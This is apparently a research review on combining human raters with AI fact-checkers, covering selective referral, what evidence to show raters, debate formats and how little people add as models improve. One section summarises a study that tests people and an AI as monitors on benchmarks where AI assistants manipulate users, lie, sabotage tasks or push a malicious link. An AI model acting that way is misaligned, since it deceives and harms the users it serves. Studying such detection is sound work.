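| Arrangement | AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised human | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
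| Full delegation | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The tree beats advised people because a second person has no earlier verdict to defend, but on these averages it only ties with the AI alone. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if their errors were independent, so people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

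The results were worst where people could barely do the task. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The tree beat people who received ordinary advice, but it lost by 6 points to people who saw the AI's verdict along with its accuracy rate. When people are close to guessing, a second guess is a poor way to settle a dispute, and persuading them to follow the AI works better.

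Only one of the ten datasets involves fact-checking, and it is weak evidence. It comes from the experiment in which a language model's fact-checks of political headlines did not help people tell true from false. The model was right on only 52% of the 40 headlines, because it was unsure about most of the true ones and the researchers counted unsure answers as wrong. The tree scored 3 points higher than people who had the model's advice, but the uncertainty range runs from 4 points lower to 10 points higher.

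Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best people for disputed cases. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, they sorted people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. When the second person came from the top group, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and by 5.6 points for the strongest. When the second person came from the bottom group, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice. The idea makes sense for fact-checking, where lay people could judge every claim and professionals only the disputes. But the researchers sorted people by the same verdicts they used in the tree, so some of the top group were just lucky, and the real gain would probably be smaller.

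A live test could also turn out differently, because people may check less carefully when they know that someone else will settle any dispute. The recorded verdicts cannot show this effect.

The tree might work best as part of selective referral, though neither team tested this combination. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right about 92% of the time on the sentences where it was confident, and individual raters were right roughly 76% of the time. Two agreeing raters would be right only about 91% of the time even if their errors were independent, so the tree would not improve on the AI there. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than a single rater. In the copying model, the tree beats the AI on these sentences no matter how strongly the errors are correlated. It would need about 1.5 human verdicts per doubtful sentence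 instead of 5.5. It would be right about 72% of the time if errors were independent, roughly as often as the majority vote, and somewhat less often if errors were shared.

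## What should people be shown when a doubtful claim reaches them?

Jain and colleagues' system gathers evidence and reaches a verdict before it refers a sentence to a person. The designer has to decide how much of this the person sees. Judging by most of the experiments, people should see the evidence but not the verdict, though the benefit was modest and faded as raters gained practice.

The AI's output may not help people judge doubtful claims. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences it referred, and a person working alone did better. In the experiment with Wikipedia statements, people who saw the AI's probability for a doubtful statement did hardly better than people who didn't. But a verdict can come with quotations, which, unlike a probability, give people evidence they can use even when the verdict is wrong.

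### Ten versions of the screen

Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight groups each saw a different selection from the five parts of the AI's output. The search results listed the AI's queries and the pages they turned up, with a snippet from each page. The evidence was a numbered list of the most relevant word-for-word quotations from those pages. The other three parts were the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence, which was given in a form such as "low (65%)".

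The last group saw two complete outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All raters could also search the web, and those with AI assistance read several warnings that the assistance might be misleading.

The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences. The AI's verdicts were right on about 169 of these and wrong on 111.

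| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong.)

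Search results with evidence were the only form of assistance that made raters significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.023). They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence had much larger effects, both good and bad. Compared with unaided raters, the group shown all three got about 25 more sentences right where the AI was right but 18 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of 7. The group shown only the evidence gained about 17.

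When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though that confidence was never above 62% on these sentences. This was true both of raters who saw the confidence along with everything else and of those who saw only the verdict and the confidence. Raters who saw only the verdict seemed to be harmed less, and the difference between them and unaided raters could be due to chance.

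Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still be sound when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, so a rater who sees only the quotations can draw a better one. But they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were sound, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the evidence itself misleads.

The statistical case for showing people evidence is not strong. The researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the unaided group, and even if none of them worked, the chance that at least one would look this good could be as high as 20%. Evidence did significantly better than only two of the other eight forms, the opposed outputs and the verdict with confidence.

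Every version of the assistance made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most, perhaps because there was so much to read. The advantage of evidence shrank when raters could earn a bonus for accuracy. With the bonus, those who had evidence were right 72.4% of the time and those who worked unaided 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not stop raters from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

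### Could the verdict help on easier claims?

A verdict does more good and less harm if the AI is right more often. Suppose that the accuracies in the "AI right" and "AI wrong" columns stayed the same and only the AI's own accuracy changed. If the AI is right on a share p of the claims, then

accuracy with evidence = 79.3p + 64.0(1 − p)

accuracy with evidence, reasoning and verdict = 86p + 45(1 − p).

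Showing people the AI's verdict works better than the other kind of assistance when p exceeds about 74%. Once p exceeds about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than people with either kind of assistance, so the AI should make the final call. Showing a person the verdict is therefore the best choice only when p is between about 74% and 76%, which is true of almost no claims.

The calculation is rough, because claims that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. But Jain and colleagues got a similar result in a later round, when they varied the assistance with the AI's confidence. On sentences where the AI was more confident, fuller output seemed to help raters more than evidence did. Varying the assistance still didn't improve on using one kind throughout, probably because the AI alone did better on those sentences.

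The answer changes if a person has to decide every claim. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. At that rate, the same formulas give an accuracy of 81% for people who see the AI's verdict and reasoning, and 77% for people who see only the evidence. Both are below the AI's accuracy, but an organization that can't let the AI decide may get better verdicts by showing people everything.

### How much of the 91.3% came from the evidence?

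Jain and colleagues report their highest score, 91.3%, for selective referral to people who had the evidence and decided by majority vote. Their ten groups were too small for majority votes, so they ran another round with search results and evidence, open to everyone who had taken part before. Each sentence got about six ratings from a pool of 264 raters. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. With these majority votes, selective referral beat full delegation by 3.6 points.

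The 91.3% was significantly higher than the 89.3% the researchers had obtained from unaided majority votes (p = 0.001). They equalized the number of votes per sentence, but not the raters' experience. The unaided votes came from the first round, whereas the raters with evidence may have done the task before. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the evidence from any effect of practice.

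A later round ran assisted and unassisted versions at the same time to separate the two, with an average of 471 people in each version. The table shows the overall accuracy of selective referral with majority votes.

| What raters saw in the later round | Accuracy of selective referral |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
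| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest output lowered individual raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters (p = 0.004).

Unaided raters achieved half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The other half may not be due to the evidence either, because the later round had fewer votes per sentence, which usually makes a majority vote less accurate.

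Practiced raters may have learned to find the evidence that the AI had been finding for them. Between the ten-group experiment and the later round, individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose by almost 7 points without the AI's evidence, but only from 73.3% to roughly 75% with it. However, people could take part in several versions of the later round, so some "unaided" raters may already have seen the AI's quotations for a sentence, which would make the evidence look less useful than it is.

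If practice is the explanation, evidence is most useful to an organization that relies on newcomers or volunteers. Withholding the verdict was the better choice in both rounds.

### Passages or explanations?

The danger of a convincing explanation was already apparent with much weaker AI. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The 200 claims, half of them true, came from a collection that people had written using Wikipedia, with the aim of fooling others. For each claim, a search program retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and GPT-3.5 used them to write a verdict and a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, checked 20 claims each.

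| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with the explanation were about as accurate as people with the paragraphs (74% and 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help at all. Many said the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the logic was wrong.

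Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* that wrong AI labels misled crowdworkers, but that the workers were less confident in the answers they got wrong as a result. Asking people how sure they are might therefore help identify verdicts that need a second look.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a newer model in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. An AI had extracted facts from three news articles about wildlife research, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of the AI's answers with plausible wrong ones, such as Alberta for a study in Scotland. They then asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each, about 30% of which were wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third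 saw an AI explanation. The researchers told the AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong one was wrong.

| | Whole article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group. Someone who accepted every answer would have been 70% accurate overall and caught no wrong answers.

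People who saw explanations also rated the AI that had extracted the answers as more trustworthy (5.4 out of 7) than people who saw the article (4.1) or the paragraphs (4.3), although the AI was no more accurate for them.

In this experiment, people who saw only the retrieved paragraphs rejected more right answers than people who saw the whole article, a problem that Jain and colleagues did not find. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. This would matter most for answers that summarize several parts of an article. The raters who checked chatbot sentences could search further if the quotations were not enough, but people in this experiment could not open the article. Excerpts are probably safer when people can follow them to the full source.

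### Does an explanation mislead people who can see the evidence?

In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, people who had both the evidence and an explanation still did poorly when the AI was wrong. More recently, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such effect of explanations in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim, everyone saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

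The AI was wrong on half of the claims. People chose to use its wrong verdict 39% of the time when they were shown an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they were shown an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when they were shown neither. These differences could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand.

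The studies conflict less than they seem to. Every group in this experiment saw the AI's verdict, so it tested whether an explanation adds to any harm the verdict may do, not whether people would be better off without the verdict. People also chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so anyone with doubts could avoid judging whether the claim was true. Someone who has to make the final call on a referred claim may not have that option.

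The explanations also differed because they pointed to specific passages in the two documents, which made them easier to check. One explanation, about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build, quoted a passage saying that one on a good site could do so "in three years or less". Participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by comparing the explanations with the documents. This might be harder with long documents or a dozen web pages.

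Explanations also seemed to replace some of the reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. If the explanation leaves out something important, people who skip the documents will miss it.

Showing the documents on screen probably helped. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong ones, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But according to Warren and colleagues, participants in that study opened the links only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may have helped partly because the sources looked credible, which would offer little protection when an AI cites a good source for a claim that isn't in it.

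### Arguments for both sides

Another way to avoid pushing people toward one verdict is to show them the best case for each. Results conflict more on this than on anything else. In the ten-group experiment, showing both cases neither helped nor harmed. Si and colleagues found that it protected people from wrong explanations but made right ones less useful. One false claim in their study was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. When asked to argue that this was true, GPT-3.5 falsely attributed the ranking to Wikipedia, which listed him fifth. Invented evidence like this can make the wrong side look as well supported as the right one.

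Two experiments with longer debates had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the person could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single copy.

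A single adviser that picks its side at random is a weak benchmark for debate, because it is wrong half the time. Based on the reported results, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser that argued for the truth, and 37% after hearing one that argued against it. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more often, they would do as well with it as with the debate once it was right about 70% of the time. Debate would then be worth trying only on claims the AI is unsure about.

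*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and took little-known scientific and technological developments as its topics. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a three-round debate, but did not rise among people who dealt with a single adviser. Some of that rise may not reflect learning, because the debate group started below 50% and would have improved by guessing at random, but it ended above 50%.

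Several differences could explain why debate did not help the raters who checked chatbot sentences. Jain and colleagues had not trained their AI to argue both sides, and its two outputs did not respond to each other. Together, the outputs were twice as long as any other form of assistance, and raters may have ignored them.

Offering alternatives is not enough if the AI has no evidence for them. Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores. On questions the model got wrong when answering alone, the majority vote was right 20.6% of the time among people who saw the candidates and 36.7% among unaided people. On one set of factual questions, overall accuracy was 26 points lower with the candidates than without. The assistant could not search the web, so it answered from memory. The researchers caution that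 they did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that showing the AI's two most likely answers helped mainly when its suggestions were right.

Debate also takes longer. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment lasted about 11 minutes per claim, while raters in the ten-group experiment averaged about four minutes per sentence.

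## How much do people still add as the AI improves?

With one of the best AI models of mid-2026, people would add almost nothing to accuracy on the Wikipedia statements. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues redid their calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. Agarwal and colleagues predict that selective referral would raise this to 86.7%, and that having a person advised by the AI decide every statement would lower it to 83.0%.

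No participant saw Sol's assessments. The researchers combined them with V(x), the accuracy of people who saw an AI assessment of x. They had measured V(x) with GPT-4o in July 2024.

### The same statements with a newer model

To save money, the researchers used 5,000 statements picked at random. They asked each model to state the probability that each statement was true. For GPT-4o, they also had the token probabilities from the original experiment.

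| AI | Full delegation | Advised human | Selective referral | Claims referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probabilities, no web | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated probabilities, no web | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated probabilities, no web | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated probabilities, web | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

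The first row shows the AI that the participants actually worked with. Having people decide every claim with that AI's advice was slightly better than leaving every claim to the AI. With Sol, having people decide would produce 34 more mistakes per 1,000 claims than leaving them all to the AI, because a person who overrules a confident AI is wrong more often when the AI is better.

The gain from selective referral falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (calculated before rounding). Sol refers less than a third as many claims as GPT-4o did, and people's average lead on the referred claims shrinks from about 5 points to about 3. Most of the claims Sol refers fall near the confidence threshold, where people have little advantage.

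Sol would refer 139 of 1,000 claims to people. At 45 seconds each, checking them would take less than two hours and yield about four more correct verdicts. That is roughly 25 minutes per additional correct verdict, not much longer than the 20 minutes in the original experiment. People would still need fairly little time to correct each mistake, but they could be expected to correct only a few.

People would never see most of Sol's mistakes. Its accuracy on the 139 referred claims is between 50% and 69%, so those claims would contain between 43 and 70 of its 136 mistakes. The rest, between half and two-thirds of the total, would be on claims Sol decided alone.

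The gain from people seems to be smaller with Sol mostly because Sol is a better model than GPT-4o, although Sol could also search the web and GPT-4o could not. Without web access, Sol would still gain only 0.7 points from people, who could search. Web access improved Sol's own performance by 6 points, about 15 times what people would add once Sol had that access.

Relying on stated probabilities weakens the comparison, because models tend to round them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost 6 points when it stated its probabilities, leaving it barely above the 66% that always answering "true" would score on this sample. The 86.4% may therefore understate Sol's accuracy. More precise probabilities might also make it easier to pick out the claims that people should decide.

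With web access, Sol could also have found the FEVEROUS database and looked up the answers. Agarwal and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain its score, because Sol still disagreed with so many of the labels.

### Would people respond to a new AI in the same way?

The predictions assume that a person who sees "60% likely to be true" from Sol is as accurate as a person who sees the same number from GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this follows from the conditions that justified their original method. One condition is that the information a person finds is unrelated to the information the AI has, within the true statements and separately within the false ones.

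That condition is less plausible for an AI that searches the web. GPT-4o relied on memory, so when it was unsure, a person could often find a page that settled the claim. If Sol is still unsure after a search, such a page may not exist or may be hard to interpret, and a person who spends 45 seconds on Google will probably have the same trouble. The whole gain would disappear if people's accuracy on the referred claims were only about 3 points lower than predicted.

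The prediction for people advised by AI could be too pessimistic. It assumes that they would overrule Sol as readily as participants overruled GPT-4o in 2024, but many people have had two more years to get used to good AI. Someone who had learned to accept all of Sol's verdicts would avoid the 3.4-point loss, but wouldn't improve on those verdicts.

Measuring how much people still add requires showing them a current model's assessments. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared full delegation, advised humans and selective referral using a model newer than Sol.

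### When the labels are wrong

As an AI improves, more of its apparent mistakes turn out to be mistakes in the reference labels. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen statements on which Sol disagreed with the label. Sol was wrong on 8 of them, and the label was incorrect or ambiguous on the other 12.

Sol's verdict differed from the label on 13.6% of all statements. If the 20 are typical of these disagreements, the label was wrong in about 8.2% of all statements and Sol was wrong in the other 5.4%. Sol's true accuracy would then be about 95% instead of 86.4%. This estimate is slightly high, because it counts ambiguous cases as correct and leaves out any statements on which Sol and the label were both wrong.

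Twenty statements is also a very small sample, so the share of disagreements in which Sol was actually wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which puts its accuracy between 91% and 97%. The researchers' earlier check of 50 statements suggests that faulty labels are common enough to matter.

Faulty labels therefore affect roughly 80 statements in 1,000, while the predicted gain from people is about 4 in 1,000. That doesn't automatically make the gain an illusion. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong at random. Someone whose true accuracy is a will then have a measured accuracy of

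a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

Random label errors would shrink the measured difference between two arrangements to 1 − 2e times the true difference, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. If 8% of the labels are wrong, that factor is 0.84. A measured gain of 0.4 points would then correspond to a true gain of about 0.5, and the measured loss of 3.4 points from letting people with AI advice decide everything would correspond to a true loss of about 4.

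But label errors are probably not random. Sol should have low confidence on statements that nobody can settle, so the referred claims may include many of them. A person who scores better than Sol on such a claim has only agreed with a questionable label. Because the predicted gain is very small, a handful of these claims per thousand could create or hide it. The audit can't show whether this happened, because it sampled claims where Sol's answer differed from the label, not the claims Sol would refer to people.

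The loss from having advised people decide everything is much harder to explain away, since it is more than eight times as large.

### Nine sets of questions

Xu and colleagues tested people alongside GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that is newer than GPT-4o, and also found a gain of 0.4 points. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 420 people answered a total of 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. Prolific had screened the participants for experience in evaluating AI, but they were not experts in the subjects. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so they were not strictly unaided.

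Three of the collections tested whether people and the AI could recognize deception. They contained records of AI assistants at work, and the task was to judge whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious. Some of the assistants were secretly pursuing another goal.

The table shows results on the 60% of questions that the researchers had not used to set their thresholds. The last column uses one of the two best rules, under which a person's verdict counts only if the AI's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than the people's confidence.

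| Collection | Questions about | Majority vote of people | GPT-5-mini | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short facts | 81.7% | 98.3% | Not tested |
| FACTS Search | Facts that require a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY | Long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
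| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Manipulation of a user | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Lies told to a user | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Sabotage during a task | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All except SimpleQA | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The researchers left SimpleQA out of the combinations because the AI made almost no mistakes on it. On the remaining 952 questions, the combination got just four more right than the AI alone. Three of these were in FACTS Search, the collection most like fact-checking, where the gain was 1.6 points. The fourth was in GPQA Diamond, where the correct answer was always the first option because of how the researchers prepared the data.

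A gain of four questions could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would reach statistical significance only 5.4% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no gain. They had planned to detect a gain of 1.6 points, the size Jain and colleagues found, and calculated that this would take 1,500 questions. They collected enough, but after setting some aside to choose thresholds, they had only 952 left for the test.

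The study gives better evidence of why the gain was small. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored about 78%. The rules captured about a twentieth of that potential gain. They left between 93% and 99% of the questions to the AI, because its confidence did little to indicate where people would do better.

On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the AI was more confident in the right one only about half the time. Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of measuring confidence and 20 recalibrated versions, and none did noticeably better than chance.

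The AI's confidence was a much better guide on a set of 191 questions from eight of the collections, where it was more confident in the right answer about 81% of the time. This may be partly because its confidence distinguished hard collections from easy ones. A fact-checking organization would need confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones among similar claims.

### Do people and AI make different kinds of mistakes?

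Xu and colleagues read the questions on which people and the AI disagreed and found patterns that confidence did not reveal. In FACTS Search, people beat the AI on 12 questions, each of which needed only one fact that a search could find, such as the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The AI did better on questions that linked several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

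In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when an assistant steered a conversation toward getting someone's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognized forms of fraud familiar from everyday life, and the AI caught deviations from instructions, such as a payment of the wrong amount.

A rule could use such patterns by sending certain kinds of claims to people, however confident the AI is. The patterns are tentative, because the researchers found them after seeing the answers and had few examples. People and the AI also both did poorly on SHADE-Arena. About two-thirds of its records contained sabotage, so someone who called every assistant suspicious would have scored about 67%, well above both.

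### Two ways to help with the hardest questions

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of extra help with new participants, using the 10% of questions in each collection where the AI was least confident (20% for BIG-Bench).

In one setup, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split the question into smaller tasks, about nine on average, and answered each one. Fifty-nine people then answered the tasks on which the AI was less than 80% confident, about a fifth of the total. The AI made the final call by combining all the answers.

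The table shows the accuracy of individual participants on the 122 questions that the researchers kept for the test.

| | AI alone was right (46 questions) | AI alone was wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without this assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People who saw two AI answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People who answered smaller tasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
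| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The AI's two suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 10 points, to about the AI's own level. Most of that gain came from questions the AI could already answer. On questions the AI got wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They seemed to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

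Splitting the question had very uneven results. On the 20 doubtful questions from FACTS Search, majority votes were right on 11 with splitting and 9 without it, while the AI alone was right on 6. A question that links several facts is easy to split into separate searches, and people could do the ones the AI had failed at.

The method also helped with the long stories, but people contributed almost nothing to that improvement because the AI did nearly all of those tasks itself. On the deception questions, the final verdict was wrong every time. In one record, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The AI split the case into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

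The researchers added each form of assistance to selective referral, but neither improved on the simple combination. The scores over all 952 questions were 69.3% with two suggested answers and 69.2% with smaller tasks.

Experts might have done better than these participants, especially on the science questions, and the AI may have seen some of the public collections during its training. Either would make people look less useful than they are. But GPT-5-mini was not the strongest model even when the study began, and a stronger one would have made fewer mistakes for people to find.

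### How accurate are AI fact-checkers on their own?

Sol's score on Wikipedia statements doesn't show how well AI handles the claims that professional fact-checkers choose. On political claims, the best-known large test gave much worse results, though with older models. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to match PolitiFact's exact rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

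The researchers scored them by macro F1. For each of the six ratings, this measure combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with the share of claims with that rating that it found. It then averages the six results, and a perfect score is 1. Standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning models scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models scored lower with search than without it and hardly ever cited a source.

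The six-point scale explains some of the low scores. A model that rates a claim "False" when PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" gets no credit, though either verdict is a reason not to believe the claim. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a much older model, was right nearly 70% of the time when the researchers reduced the ratings to true and false.

Models did far better when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, with scores as high as 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information, not the ability to reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the first three retrieved for 96% of claims, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the rating.

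The same problem affects the results with web search. GPT-4o linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and in those cases it may have been repeating a professional's verdict. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well GPT-4o would check new claims, which are the ones a fact-checking organization needs to check.

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR tested current chatbots for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. It worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Every chatbot rejected that premise.

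On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR also counted complete failures, meaning answers that did nothing to challenge the story and searches whose relevant first-page links offered only false information. Chatbots failed this way less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often than the links, although they still debunked most of the stories. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions.

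All 30 questions contained a false premise, so a chatbot that rejected every premise would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often chatbots wrongly reject true stories. A fact-checker that often did this would be of little use, even if it resisted propaganda well.

Fact-checkers have also asked chatbots about the claims they work on. Full Fact (2026) reports that several models gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects such as AI-generated images and wars. This happened both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. These examples show that chatbots can still get a claim wrong when a published fact-check exists, but they don't give an error rate.

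Chatbots did better on more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. The most common faults were outdated information, missing qualifications and answers that changed from day to day.

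TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, gives examples of the errors. On September 15, the Chinese model DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to August 1 but left in the arrivals on August 1. To catch that, a person would need to notice that the count included one extra day. Asking the AI again might be easier, because most of the other answers to the question were right.

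Software built for fact-checking may already be well ahead of general chatbots. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, has spent years building automated fact-checkers. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes how his latest AI agent, which he had tuned on about 200 earlier examples, checked 82 photos from X overnight without supervision.

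One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and checked when that version was released, which few people would have thought to do. The Xbox version did not reach North American stores until June 2005.

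Caulfield calls the results brilliant but says they still require human validation. The agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark in some AI-generated images, so he checked a couple of the photos for it himself, which took about thirty seconds. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising AI that checks claims in large batches.

Caulfield's account is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because he built the agent, chose which examples to show and gives no error rate. It also doesn't show what his validation adds. A person who reviews every check before publication is an advised human, and Agarwal and colleagues predict that this arrangement would lower Sol's accuracy by 3.4 points. Their prediction is for lay people who see only a probability, whereas Caulfield is an expert who can follow the agent's links to its sources. If he recorded the agent's verdicts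 before changing them, he could measure whether these advantages are enough to make his corrections outnumber his mistakes.

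## What else changes when the AI has the last word?

Letting an AI decide most claims affects more than accuracy. People spend much less time checking, mainly because they never see the claims the AI decides. They may also become worse at checking claims on their own, and readers may not believe a verdict even if it is right.

### Where does the saved time come from?

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who decided every statement with AI advice spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each. Selective referral with advice cut that average by 24.5 seconds.

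| Arrangement | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|
| Unaided human | 48.3 seconds |
| Advised human | 44.6 seconds |
| Selective referral with advice | 20.0 seconds |
| Selective referral without advice | 16.0 seconds |
| Full delegation | 0 seconds |

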